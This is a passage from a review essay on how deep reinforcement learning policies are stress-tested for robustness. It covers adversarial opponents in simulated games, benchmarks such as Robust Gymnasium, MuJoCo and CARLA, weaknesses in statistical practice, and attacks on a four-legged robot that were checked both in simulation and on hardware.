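With masking, the runner did worse against a normal opponent, but the adversary could almost never beat it. This is strong evidence that the adversary won by affecting what the runner observed, not by blocking it. The team also tried opponents that moved at random or lay limp. These won less than 1% of races and sumo matches, so being unfamiliar was not enough to beat the victim. But the same two opponents won 30–50% of games in the penalty shootout, so a high win rate there is less impressive.

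The sumo results were weaker. A wrestler that falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two, fewer than normal opponents won. The team had also changed a rule, because the original game counted a fall before any contact as a draw, and some of the adversary's wins came from such falls.

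The adversary did poorly against ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what they observe, and an ant observes 15 numbers about its opponent's joints, while a humanoid observes 24. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple than a two-legged one, and the comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

Retraining the runner against a mixture of the adversary and a normal opponent cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The team then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and this adversary won at least as often as the old one. It tripped the runner instead of confusing it, which suggests the retraining fixed one weakness but left others.

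The team called its threat model physically realistic, meaning that the attacker could act only through a body. They presented the work as a proof of concept and did not claim that any real vehicle has this weakness. But they argued that attacking a fixed victim matches practice, since developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a policy and then freeze it. Gleave later recommended using such attacks to test safety-critical policies, because the victims had performed well against ordinary opponents.

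Gleave and colleagues point out another reason, besides cost, for avoiding cars. Driving is partly cooperative, so even the best possible policy may be exploitable. For example, any pedestrian can hold up a car that always stops for pedestrians, and few people would call that a defect. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, losing to a flailing opponent is much more clearly a failure.

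### Victims that anyone could download

The 2019 study used victims whose trained weights a group at OpenAI had already published. Training them at the speed of the adversaries' training would have taken another 11 to 23 days each, so downloading them saved a good deal of computing. It also made the explanation possible, because the team needed control of the runner's inputs to mask it and access to its weights to retrain it. The team also recorded activity inside the victims' networks and found that adversaries caused patterns far from those caused by normal opponents.

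Researchers usually need this to find out why an attack works, although an attacker can do without it. If a company had let the team play against a closed policy, the team could have trained an adversary and reported its win rate, but could not have run the masking test.

Relying on public policies also limited the sample. The published collection had three victims for the shootout, three for humanoid sumo, four for ant sumo and one runner for the race. The 86% result therefore comes from a single trained network. It supports the claim that such weaknesses can occur, but it is little evidence of how often training produces them.

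### Simulated arms

Simulated arms run on the same kind of physics engine, with grippers and objects added. Gu and colleagues include three families of them in Robust Gymnasium. One has a seven-joint Fetch arm that reaches, pushes, slides, or picks up and places objects on a table. Another puts a Franka arm in a kitchen with a microwave and cabinets. The third, robosuite, offers seven arms, eight grippers and six kinds of controller for tasks such as opening doors and wiping tables.

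The policy usually receives joint readings and the exact positions of objects, and it outputs joint commands or small movements of the gripper. Robosuite can also supply camera images, but Gu and colleagues switched them off when they compared three training methods on door-opening and lifting. Each attempt in that comparison lasted at most 300 actions at 20 per second, or 15 seconds of simulated time. Simulating contact makes each step slower to compute than in Atari, and rendering camera images slows it further.

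### Robust Gymnasium

Before Robust Gymnasium, according to Gu and colleagues, researchers often tested each new method on its own set of tasks, against the one kind of disturbance it was designed to resist. Their benchmark lets a researcher assemble a test in steps:

1. Choose a task from one of eleven families, which range from simple two-dimensional games to humanoids with hands and teams of policies that each control part of a body.
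2. Choose which part of the loop to disturb. Besides the observation, the action or the simulated world, a researcher can alter the reward, although not every task supports every option.
3. Choose how to disturb it. Noise can be random or adversarial, the robot's own body can change (a longer torso, for example), or something outside it can change, such as the wind or the position of a table.
4. Choose when. The disturbance can occur at every step, at intervals or once per attempt, and either throughout training or only in the final test.

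In one comparison, the team trained HalfCheetah policies with PPO, a standard deep RL algorithm that Gleave and colleagues also used. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions. Scores fell as the noise grew, and they fell most for policies trained without noise. Methods designed for robustness also struggled. OMPO, for example, did much worse on Ant when gravity varied between one and roughly two times its normal strength and the wind also changed. The Ant experiment is better understood as a stress test than as a forecast, since factory robots won't face double gravity.

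On the door and lifting tasks, where features such as the door's distance and handle height varied together, the RSC method gave steadier results than two others, ATLA and DBC. PCRPO, a method for learning under safety limits, scored higher with disturbances than without them.

The benchmark can also use a large language model as the adversary. The model receives a description of the task, the current reward and the policy's next observation, and returns an altered version of that observation. In a test on Ant, this lowered PPO's score more than random noise from the same range did, and attacking every 100 steps did more harm than attacking every 500. However, the example code printed by Gu and colleagues gives the permitted range only in the instructions to the model and does not check that the reply stays within it. If some replies went outside the range, the comparison with random noise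 would be unfair.

The results are useful for finding weaknesses but give rather limited evidence for ranking the methods. The team trained each method only three to five times, and many of the comparisons applied the disturbance during training as well as testing. Those comparisons measure how well a method learns under disturbance, not how well a policy trained in normal conditions handles an unexpected one.

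### Traffic simulators and CARLA

Small traffic simulators reduce driving to the movements of a few rectangles. In highway-env, a popular open-source example, the policy by default receives the positions and speeds of its own car and four others. Once per simulated second, it chooses whether to change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. The other cars follow simple formulas for keeping their distance and changing lanes. Because highway-env doesn't have to render camera images, it runs on an ordinary laptop.

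CARLA adds streets, buildings, weather, pedestrians and traffic lights, which it draws with a video game engine. A policy can receive simulated camera images and laser scanner readings, and it controls steering, throttle and brakes. This needs a graphics card and takes far more time per step. If one copy of CARLA ran at 20 steps a second, an attack like Gleave and colleagues' would take as long as on a physical robot, although a team can shorten this by running several copies.

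CARLA simulates driving closely enough that researchers sometimes treat it as an example of autonomous driving itself. Gleave and colleagues, for instance, cite the paper that introduced CARLA when they list autonomous driving among the uses of reinforcement learning. Researchers need separate evidence to tell whether a failure in CARLA would also occur in a real vehicle.

### Why MuJoCo is still common

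Robustness researchers still test on simulated walking bodies, even though more realistic simulators exist. Ten of the eleven task families in Robust Gymnasium run on MuJoCo. Gu and colleagues found only one earlier benchmark with the same purpose, and it consisted of six MuJoCo tasks.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is a typical case. It is motivated by the risk that small errors in a policy's actions pose for autonomous driving and robot manipulation. The method trains a second estimate of the future score, which assumes an adversary will alter every action as harmfully as a set limit allows, and uses it to make the policy more cautious. The paper tests this method on Walker2d, Hopper, Humanoid, Ant and HalfCheetah, plus two simpler two-dimensional tasks.

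On Ant, an ordinary PPO policy averaged 2,964 points without disturbance, 2,429 with random changes to its actions and −114 under the strongest attack. The new method raised these averages to 3,135, 2,588 and 523. For both kinds of policy, the strongest attack lowered the average far more than random changes did.

The experiment also shows that researchers who moved to hardware would lose the ability to repeat training many times. The two main tables of results cover 32 combinations of task and method, with at least ten training runs each. At 2 million steps a run, that is about 640 million steps. One physical robot taking 20 steps a second would need about 370 days of continuous practice to complete them. Few robotics laboratories could repeat training ten times for one method, let alone for every method being compared.

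Other recent papers follow a broadly similar pattern. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) start from the needs of real-world robots in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*. Their attacker has full access to the network and alters its inputs, focusing on the most important ones, such as particular joint angles. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) study errors in the reward in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*. One of their experiments uses MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds even simpler than Atari. A handful of papers can't establish how common each substitute is, but they show that researchers concerned about real machines still publish results from very simple tasks.

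Authors seldom explain the choice at length. Nie and colleagues describe the MuJoCo tasks only as having "complex environment dynamics". In *dataRLsec*, Pandian and Kshetri (2026) study what happens when someone corrupts the recorded data a HalfCheetah policy learns from, and propose a defence that trains the policy by imitation, giving less weight to suspicious recordings. They are more explicit about why they chose MuJoCo, citing its "relevant model optimization, accuracy, and speed", and add that it is free and open source.

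Speed and price are good reasons to test in simulation. Accuracy is a weaker reason here, because HalfCheetah isn't a model of any particular machine, and Pandian and Kshetri don't compare it with one. Gu and colleagues stress another advantage of shared tasks. If every team invents its own test, the test may suit the team's own method. A well-known task makes that harder to hide, although critics doubt how much a high score on it means.

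### What each substitute leaves out

The table below describes the usual versions of these tasks, but researchers can add some of the missing parts themselves. Delay, for example, is easy to add because a program can hold back each action for a few steps. The last column depends as much on the threat model as on the simulator. An attacker who controls a simulated body or car has to obey the simulator's physics, but one who rewrites the policy's inputs is limited only by the researcher's choice of ε.

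| Substitute | Camera input | Delay | Contact | People | Limits on what an attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | Exact screen images, with no lens, glare or blur | None; the game waits | None | None | None on pixels, apart from ε |
| MuJoCo bodies | Usually none; exact joint readings instead | None; the simulator waits | Simplified, mostly between feet and ground | None, though some games add a second robot | Physical only if the attacker controls a body |
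| Simulated arms | Often none; exact object positions instead | Usually none | Simplified friction and rigid parts | Usually none | Physical only if the attacker controls an arm or object |
| Small traffic simulators | Usually none; exact positions and speeds of nearby cars instead | Usually none | Collisions count as failures, with little or no tyre physics | Drivers who follow simple formulas | Physical only if the attacker controls a car |
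| CARLA | Rendered images, without many faults of real cameras | Optional; the simulator can wait or keep running | Simplified tyres and collisions | Scripted drivers and pedestrians | Physical if the attacker controls road users or objects, but not if it edits images |

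## What do the simple benchmarks measure?

A result from a simulated walking body may not apply to a car because the two have little in common. It may not apply to another simulated walking body either, and researchers can check that without hardware. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton ran such a check with Hopper, the one-legged MuJoCo robot.

### Two versions of Hopper

OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, two popular collections of test tasks, each include a Hopper. Both versions run on MuJoCo and require the policy to make a robot hop forward without falling over. DeepMind's robot has an extra link in its torso, with one more joint for the policy to control. Gym rewards the policy for staying upright and moving forward, subtracts a small penalty for large torques, and ends the attempt when the robot topples. DeepMind's version gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and always runs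 for 1,000 steps, so a robot that falls early can spend the rest of the attempt on the ground with no reward.

Voelcker and colleagues tested four training methods. SAC is a standard deep RL algorithm. MBPO and ALM build on SAC by also learning to predict what the robot will do next and using the predictions in training. DIAYN receives no reward for hopping and instead trains a policy to produce a set of behaviours that a second network can tell apart, in the hope that some will be useful later. The team trained the first three methods with 30 random seeds (the starting numbers that determine every random choice in a training run). They also tried a Gym version that doesn't stop when the robot falls.

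| Method | Gym | Gym, no stop after a fall | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Solves the task | About the same | Struggles |
| MBPO | As good as SAC or better | Struggles | No reward |
| ALM | As good as SAC or better | About the same | No reward |
| DIAYN | Varied movements, in the original DIAYN paper | Not reported | Still poses |

A researcher who saw only the Gym results would conclude that learning to predict does no harm and may help, while one who saw only the DeepMind results would conclude that it ruins training. The rule about falling explains part of the difference for MBPO but little for ALM, so the rest must come from the extra joint, the reward or some combination. DIAYN's result also depends on the version. Still poses are easy to tell apart, and DeepMind's version lets the robot hold one on the ground until time runs out. The team judged DIAYN by looking at its movements,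 so that comparison has no score.

TD-MPC2, a newer method that learns to predict, does well on DeepMind's Hopper, so the result doesn't apply to all such methods. All four tested methods were first published with Gym results, and the team kept the published settings. MBPO and ALM still did poorly after moderate retuning. Part of a Gym score may therefore reflect how long a method's inventors spent working with Gym. Image classification benchmarks have held up better. Voelcker and colleagues cite work in which classifiers kept their ranking on a newly collected test set.

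The study compares training methods and does not measure the robustness of finished policies. The team trained new policies for each version of the task and did not test any policy on the other version or under disturbances. The study also covers only one robot. I read it as a warning that when a robustness paper ranks training methods on a few MuJoCo tasks, the ranking may depend on arbitrary details. Repeating the comparison on a second version of the task would be an easy check. More broadly, *Building2Building* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for controlling buildings, still describes it as unclear whether progress on games and robot tasks carries over to other domains.

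### Walking with a few dozen numbers

Another reason for doubt is how little a policy needs to do well on these tasks. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, replaced the neural network with a single table of numbers M, so that the action is just

a = M s

where s is the list of joint positions and speeds. Gym's Hopper has 11 inputs and three outputs, so M contains 33 numbers. To train it, the team made small random changes δ to M, ran attempts with each change added and subtracted, and moved M towards whatever scored better:

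M_new = M + (α / bσ) · Σ [ r(M + νδ) − r(M − νδ) ] · δ

Here r is the total reward of an attempt, ν sets the size of the trial changes, α sets the step size, b is the number of changes kept, and σ is the standard deviation of their rewards. For the harder tasks, the team also rescaled the inputs and discarded the least useful changes.

This method needed as little simulated experience as the best published methods, or less. On Humanoid, the hardest of the tasks, it found policies that scored over 11,500, the highest reward then reported. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that Rajeswaran and colleagues had already trained competitive linear policies in 2017 with a more conventional algorithm.

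Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, went further and removed the observations. Each joint follows a wave,

q(t) = a · sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

with its own height a, timing φ and midpoint b. All joints share two speeds, one for each half of the cycle. A conventional controller turns the target positions q into torques. With about a dozen adjustable numbers, this did roughly as well as PPO across five MuJoCo tasks and better than DDPG, an older deep RL algorithm. SAC still did best overall.

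*A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) suggests that these benchmarks reward exploiting MuJoCo's approximations more than learning a sensible way to walk. The linear policies alone don't establish that, because walking on flat ground is repetitive and a simple rhythm might work on a real robot too.

Raffin and colleagues tested this on a cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs in its joints, after training in a simulation that left out the motors' dynamics. SAC's policy drove the robot at 0.81 metres a second in simulation but only 0.04 on hardware, while the waves drove it at 0.55 in simulation and 0.36 on hardware. SAC's policy had learned rapid, jerky commands that the real robot could not follow well. The simulated ranking therefore reversed on hardware, and the more complex policy was the one that had exploited the simulator. The team deliberately did nothing to prepare either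 policy for the transfer, so the result doesn't show what a carefully trained SAC policy could do.

These findings mainly undermine the use of these tasks to test training methods. A high score on Hopper is weak evidence that a method can handle difficult control problems, because a policy with only 33 parameters can also achieve one. But if a network trained on Hopper is fragile, its failure still needs explaining.

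### Seeds, code and the number of runs

In 2018, Henderson and colleagues found that results on MuJoCo tasks could change drastically with the random seed, network shape or training settings. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), changing only the seed could produce learning curves that did not overlap. Mania and colleagues' much simpler method was also sensitive to the random seed. On Humanoid, 50 of 100 seeds reached a reward of 6,000 within 21 minutes, but others took longer, and many runs produced policies that did not consistently score well.

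Practice has improved since then. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues proposed that researchers report confidence intervals and an average that ignores the best and worst quarter of runs. If researchers compare plain averages, as they used to, a change to an algorithm that has no effect will look like an improvement about half the time. The survey reports that several well-known improvements vanished or reversed when Agarwal's team reanalysed results on a set of Atari games. Raffin and colleagues followed these recommendations with ten seeds per task. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) addresses differences in code by sharing complete records of training runs, so that researchers can compare a new method with the same baseline everyone else used.

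Ten seeds are probably too few to rank methods. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of fourteen small, classic tasks, enough to treat the resulting averages as the true ones. They then drew smaller samples, treated each as a separate study, and counted how often the confidence intervals missed the true averages. With all tasks weighted equally, 95% confidence intervals missed more than 5% of the time unless each algorithm had around 100 runs per task. Identifying the best algorithm under a weighting that no single algorithm can exploit could take 1,000 or more.

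These figures depend on the algorithms and tasks, and an algorithm that is far better than the rest on every task needs fewer runs. But published robustness comparisons tend to use three to ten runs per method and report fairly modest differences, where small samples are least reliable. Better statistics also can't fix the problem with Hopper, because even a thousand runs on Gym's version would give a precise ranking only for that version.

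The number of seeds matters much less for an existence claim, which needs only one network with the weakness.

### What a robustness score rewards

Robustness papers usually extend the benchmark by disturbing the trained policy and measuring how much reward it loses. *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* (Liu, Lee and Sarkar, 2024) did this to rank five algorithms on five MuJoCo tasks, with six seeds each. It altered observations or actions directly, with limits of 25%, 50%, 100% and 200%, and scored each policy by the percentage change in its reward.

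Measuring robustness by the percentage of score lost under attack can favour the policy that scores lower. Suppose one policy falls from 3,000 points to 1,200 under attack and another falls from 1,000 to 600 (invented numbers). The first loses 60% and the second 40%, so the second counts as more robust, although the first still scores twice as much.

The size of the limit also matters. Some of the attacks push against the policy's action in proportion to the action's size. If the policy commands a torque a, a push of 100% leaves a − a = 0, and a push of 200% leaves a − 2a = −a. At 200%, the robot receives the reverse of every command, and a policy that relies on its commands being carried out could not walk. The team suggests that such simple disturbances may represent extra friction or load. That is plausible at 25%, but I can't think of a load that would reverse the commanded torque.

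Limits on changes to images have the opposite problem, because they can be too small to matter outside a computer, like the quarter of a brightness level in Huang and colleagues' Atari attacks. Even a limit ε of a sensible size doesn't distinguish changes that are likely in nature from those that aren't. A cloud can brighten every pixel slightly, but almost nothing in nature adds a fine pattern of noise, even though both changes may have the same ε.

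Attacks that edit MuJoCo observations directly can also create physically impossible inputs. An attacker who can change each joint reading independently can, for example, change a knee's angle while its speed reads zero. If the policy fails on such an input, the network's failure is real, but it may never occur on a robot.

By the usual score, Raffin and colleagues' waves are perfectly robust to every attack on the policy's observations, because they read no observations. When the team added noise to one sensor, SAC's performance fell quickly and the other deep RL policies also got worse, but the waves were unaffected. The waves did lose performance when the team pushed the simulated robot, so a benchmark that includes pushes as well as sensor noise would at least reveal this weakness.

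The team also retrained SAC with noise on the same sensor. The new policy performed well because it had learned to ignore that sensor, which wasn't needed for the task. The original SAC policy had therefore been depending on information it didn't need, an interesting fault in deep RL that the team could not have explained from a score alone.

### Does training against attacks help with anything else?

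Adversarial training, a common defence, trains a policy against the kind of disturbance it should resist. Researchers often test the result with the same kind of disturbance, which can miss other weaknesses. For example, Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner resisted the old adversary but lost to a new one.

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, makes a stronger claim, that adversarially trained Atari policies are less robust than ordinary ones to natural changes in the image. The changes include brightness and contrast, blur, small shifts and rotations, a slight change of perspective and compression artefacts. Two of the three kinds of policy had been trained to resist small changes to pixels. One method, SA-DDQN, penalizes the network if a change within ε could make another action look best. The other, RADIAL, calculates how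 far each action's estimated score could move within ε and penalizes overlaps. The third kind had ordinary training. Korkmaz measured the damage as

impact = (normal score − score with the change) / (normal score − lowest possible score)

so 0 means no damage and 1 means total collapse.

The main table covers two games, BankHeist and Pong, and gives little support to the claim. Of its 36 values for the share of score lost, 32 are above 0.95. Nearly every policy lost almost all of its score under nearly every change, which left little difference to measure. For instance, ordinary BankHeist policies lost more than 98% of their score when the picture was moved by one pixel in each direction. The other four values all favour adversarial training. The largest difference is for blurred images in BankHeist, where the loss was 0.003 for SA-DDQN's policy and 0.983 for the ordinary one.

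The better evidence comes from varying the strength of each change. Over a range of moderate increases in brightness, the performance of the adversarially trained policies collapsed, while that of the ordinary ones barely fell. Korkmaz's explanation is that attacks on pixels mostly add fine detail, so training against them may protect a policy from changes in fine detail but leave it more exposed to broad changes such as brightness. The blur results fit this reasonably well, because blur removes fine detail and the adversarially trained policies mostly handled it better.

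I find it credible that a defence against small pixel changes can make a policy worse at something else, because one example is enough to show this. The claim that ordinary training is generally more robust to natural changes goes well beyond the evidence from two games, where the answer depends on the kind and strength of the change. Korkmaz repeats this claim in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning is Neither Robust Nor Safe*, but that paper is by the same researcher, so it isn't an independent check.

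*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) tests an attack that calculates a harmful change from one frame of one Atari game, then applies it to every frame of another. In Pong, this had an impact of 0.97, against 0.05 for random noise of the same size. The attack failed in some other games, with an impact of 0.02 in BankHeist, although a second way of calculating the change reached 0.50 there. Adversarially trained policies also shared weak points with ordinary ones. Korkmaz argues from these results that some of the weakness comes from the games themselves, though similar network designs might produce the same pattern. If the games are responsible, a study that uses only Atari could mistake a peculiarity of Atari images for a general property of deep RL.

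### The case for small tasks

The best argument for simple benchmarks is that they let a researcher change one thing, know the right answer and repeat the experiment enough times to rule out chance. This argument depends little on how closely the benchmarks resemble reality.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) presents a set of tasks built on this principle. Each task is as simple as possible and tests one ability or one known fault, and together the tasks cover many different faults. They are for algorithms that learn from human demonstrations or preferences, so the results are not direct evidence of the robustness of deep RL policies, but the method would also apply to such policies.

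One pair of tasks has only three states. The learner can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or step into the third and end the attempt. Each step earns a reward of +1 in the first task, so the learner should keep going, and −1 in the second, so it should stop at once. The GAIL algorithm trains a policy to produce behavior that a second network can't distinguish from demonstrations. Two of the three GAIL implementations tested kept going in both tasks, matching the expert in the first but doing worse than random in the second. The third stopped early in both.

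All three were supposed to be the same algorithm. On a task like Gym's Hopper, where falling ends the attempt, a bias towards long attempts would look like skill at balancing. A larger and more realistic simulation would have hidden this fault and probably given it higher scores.

Freire and colleagues also used the tasks to repair an algorithm that learns from comparisons between pairs of attempts. They suspected that it stopped exploring too early. Adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations helped on a task that required ten correct choices in a row but hurt on one that involved crossing a large grid, apparently because the learner explored too much. Making a tenth of the actions random when collecting attempts to compare gave steadier results. In a complex simulation, the bonus's two effects might have cancelled out and gone unnoticed.

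Jordan and colleagues call this scientific testing and want it to become the main kind of experiment in the field. In their survey of 144 papers from a leading 2022 conference, 91% compared algorithms on benchmarks and only 35% ran an experiment to find out how an algorithm worked. Their own example uses a map of four rooms, small enough to calculate the best possible behaviour from every position. This let them show that starting some attempts in rarely visited places improves behaviour across the whole map, which a score from the usual starting point would not reflect. Gleave and colleagues' masked runner is a good example from robustness research because the masking showed why the adversary won.

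Repeating runs on these benchmarks also takes little compute. If Nie and colleagues had used the 100 runs that Jordan and colleagues recommend, instead of ten, their comparison would have taken about 6.4 billion steps. At the speed Raffin and colleagues measured for PPO, that is about 44 days on a single processor, or a few days on a small cluster. A physical robot taking 20 steps a second would need ten years to complete the same number of steps.

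### Fit for purpose, calibrated and understood

Alan Winfield, a robotics professor at UWE Bristol, made the opposing case in *Robot simulators and why I will probably reject your paper* (Robohub, 2014). He was tired of reviewing papers that proposed an algorithm, tested it in a simulator and declared that it worked. He argued that a simulator is a scientific instrument and must be fit for its purpose, set up and calibrated for the task, and understood well enough for the user to allow for its limitations.

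Winfield wanted authors to name the simulator and its version, explain how they had validated it if they built it themselves, say which robot they simulated and how they modelled it, and share their code. He also wanted them to analyse how the simulator's limitations had probably affected the results. He admitted that one of his own most cited papers would not have met these requirements. He made his students turn off the animation and show him graphs, because shadows and reflections make a simulation look more realistic than it is.

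Much of this applies to work that doesn't involve a particular robot, except for calibration, since there is no physical Hopper to calibrate against. But Voelcker and colleagues' results show that researchers had used Hopper for years without understanding how much its rule about falling mattered. The three-state tasks would meet Winfield's criteria of purpose and understanding, because anyone can work out on paper what a correct algorithm should do. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) takes a similar position from within the field, defending old benchmarks such as Atari as scientific tools, provided that researchers understand them well and specify them exactly.

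Small tasks therefore best support claims about causes, such as that a piece of code has a bias or that a network depends on a useless sensor. They also support claims that trained networks with a particular property exist. They give much less support to rankings of training methods, which need many more seeds than most papers use and should at least survive a change of version. They give no support to claims about how robot arms or cars behave. Anyone who tests a defence on HalfCheetah and concludes that it will make factory robots safer would first need to answer Winfield's question about which robot HalfCheetah represents.

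## Do weaknesses found in simulation appear on physical robots?

A team can check a weakness found in simulation by running the same policy on a robot and disturbing it in the same way. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, believed they were the first to attack a deep RL policy on a physical robot, five years after Huang and colleagues' Atari experiments. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, compared simulation with a physical robot more closely. At ETH Zurich, they trained an adversary in simulation, then used it against the same deep RL policy in the simulator and on ANYmal, a four-legged walking robot.

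### Pushing a simulated robot

Shi and colleagues first tested a simple deep RL policy that could not see the ground. In simulation, they told it to walk forward over a flat floor at 0.4 metres a second and pushed the robot's body in four standard ways: a constant force of random size, a random force that changed every two seconds, the strongest allowed force in a new direction every two seconds, or a single shove lasting 0.2 seconds. The forces were limited to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, roughly the weight of a 10 kg bag.

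The robot did not fall once in 1,000 trials. By the reasoning used earlier for an arm with no failures, the true rate of falls under such pushes is below about 0.3%. The team then trained an adversary with the same force limit. The adversary received the same observations as the walking policy and could change its push at every step. It made the robot fall every time.

The comparison is a little unfair to the standard tests because the adversary could change its push far more often than they did, but speed was probably not the main reason for its success. A slower adversary, which acted five times a second and received no joint readings, still brought the robot down in 1.4 seconds on average. It could also alter the robot's sideways and turning commands. The team gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics similar control through a joystick for five minutes each. Three of them made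 the robot fall, and the quickest of the three needed 4 seconds on average.

The team trained another policy with domain randomization, which varies a simulator's physics and disturbances at random. During training, the policy received random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. It withstood stronger attacks than a policy trained without the pushes, but a learned adversary with the same 100-newton limit could still topple it.

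The team ran all of these tests in simulation. They couldn't reproduce the pushes accurately on the robot and did not try, so the contrast between never falling and always falling has not been confirmed physically.

### Choosing the adversary's reward

Researchers usually train an adversary on the negative of the victim's reward, so that it gains whatever the victim loses. When Shi and colleagues tried this, the adversary failed to make the robot fall. The walking policy's reward depended on many things besides staying upright, such as matching the commanded speed and keeping torques low, so a robot that walked badly collected penalties. A fall would have ended the attempt and stopped those penalties, which gave the adversary a reason not to cause one.

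Suppose the robot loses one point, and the adversary gains one, for each step of bad walking (an invented figure). An adversary that keeps the robot stumbling for another 500 steps earns 500 points, while one that knocks it over earns nothing after the fall. The scoring therefore favors prolonged stumbling over falls. Freire and colleagues' three-state tasks revealed a similar bias.

The team instead penalized the adversary for every step the robot stayed up, and gave it smaller rewards for tilting the robot, shaking it and overloading its motors. Without the penalty, the adversary again caused no falls. Without some of the smaller rewards, it still caused falls but needed roughly three times as much training.

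An engineer who had used only the usual reward might have concluded that the policy was safe, and a more accurate simulator would not have corrected the mistake. The usual reward can work for other tasks. Gym's Hopper earns reward for as long as it stays up and moves forward, so an adversary that minimizes the reward will tend to knock it over. Task details unrelated to the robot can therefore determine whether a standard attack searches for falls.

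### Errors of two and three degrees

For the physical test, the team chose a much stronger policy, which Takahiro Miki and colleagues in the same laboratory had trained with deep RL for caves and mountains. It uses 208 measurements of ground height and readings from the robot's body. The policy rarely failed in the field, and it had been used by the winning team in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in real underground sites.

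The adversary could alter two of the policy's inputs. It could change the walking commands, up to half a metre a second forwards, backwards or sideways, with some turning. It could also add an error of up to 3° to the robot's estimate of its own orientation, which a program calculates from noisy motion-sensor readings.

An error of 3° is realistic. When the team compared the robot's estimate with a motion-capture system on a flat indoor floor, the largest errors were almost that big, and errors tend to grow on slippery or uneven ground. The team also limited how fast the added error could change, to 0.3° every fiftieth of a second. It penalized adversary networks that could react too sharply to small changes in their inputs, because without this penalty they kept switching between extremes, unlike real estimation errors.

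The robot lost its balance both in simulation and in the laboratory when the adversary introduced errors of up to 3°. It stayed up in both when the team scaled the same adversary's errors down to at most 2°. To protect the hardware, the team stopped the physical runs before the robot's body hit the ground, so the laboratory falls were incomplete.

The match between simulation and the physical robot is good evidence that the weakness was not an artefact of the simulator. The threshold matched as well as the failure, since the attack stopped working somewhere between 2° and 3° in both settings. But Shi and colleagues don't report how many physical runs they made, so it is unclear whether the robot fell in every run at 3° or only in some. The 2° result is also weaker than it looks, because the team scaled down an attack designed for 3°, and an attack trained for the smaller limit might have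 succeeded.

Another limitation of the physical test is that, although the floor, motors and body were real, a program generated the errors and commands using the policy's observations. Shi and colleagues conclude that the risk of meeting such failures in operation is "non-negligible", but their motion-capture data show only that errors of this size occur, not that they occur in the harmful order and at the same time as harmful commands.

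Falls seem to depend on disturbances coinciding. In further simulations, the team let the adversary use altered commands, orientation errors, or forces of up to 15 newtons on the feet. None of these caused a fall on its own within the limits, but any two together did. A benchmark that disturbs one thing at a time would therefore have missed the weakness. The need for a combination also makes such a fall less likely to happen by chance on an ordinary walk.

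### Retraining the robot

The team then retrained the field-proven policy in simulation, replacing the usual random disturbances 5% of the time with a learned adversary that could also push the feet. New adversaries trained against the improved policy could not make it fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. They also could not make the physical robot fall while an operator added further disturbances.

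The original policy quickly lost its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, while the retrained one recovered, even though the adversary had controlled neither surface. In simulation, the retrained policy also followed commanded speeds about as well as the original, with average errors changing by less than 0.01 metres a second.

The retrained policy may still have weaknesses. With the simple policy, the team first let the adversary push only towards one side. Retraining fixed that weakness, but a new adversary made the policy fail by pushing towards the other side. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find every weakness, and a badly designed adversary can easily find none, as the trouble with the usual reward shows.

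Such weaknesses also occur outside deep RL. In simulation, the team's method also toppled a robot with a conventional controller, which plans movements from a model of the robot's body instead of using a trained network.

### The criticism of the Ant study

Shi and colleagues object to an earlier study, *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto, 2022). They argue that extreme torque failures are uncommon in practice, that MuJoCo's Ant is a simplified body, and that nobody had validated the results on a physical robot.

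Otomo and colleagues trained deep RL policies to walk as Ant and Humanoid, then changed the strength of each joint's motor by a fixed percentage:

actual torque = (1 + δ) × commanded torque, with δ between −ε and +ε

They looked for the combination of changes that lowered the reward most and ran 1,000 simulated walks at each limit from 10% to 50%. Ant's reward fell significantly once the limit reached 30%, but Humanoid's did not change at any limit.

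The objection that torque attacks are unrealistic is only partly fair. Otomo and colleagues wanted to represent motor faults and errors in a robot's model, and a motor could plausibly be 30% too weak all the time. But their strongest attack worked partly by increasing the torque in one leg until Ant tended to fall, and it is less plausible that a motor would deliver 50% more torque than commanded.

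The objection about the body is stronger, and the study's own results support it, because the same attack had no effect on Humanoid, which has a different body. Otomo and colleagues suggest that Humanoid fell so often during training that it learned to cope. But they may not have found the right attack, since their best search method did no better on Humanoid than trying random combinations. Gleave and colleagues found the opposite with a different attack, which worked on humanoids but mostly not on ants. Neither result helps much in predicting whether a real four-legged robot would fall.

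Running this search on a physical robot would have been difficult, however. The search averaged over 100 walks for each candidate and kept 120 candidates for Ant, so one round took 12,000 walks. If each walk took three minutes, one robot would need to walk continuously for 25 days, and it would fall many times.

### A printed pattern

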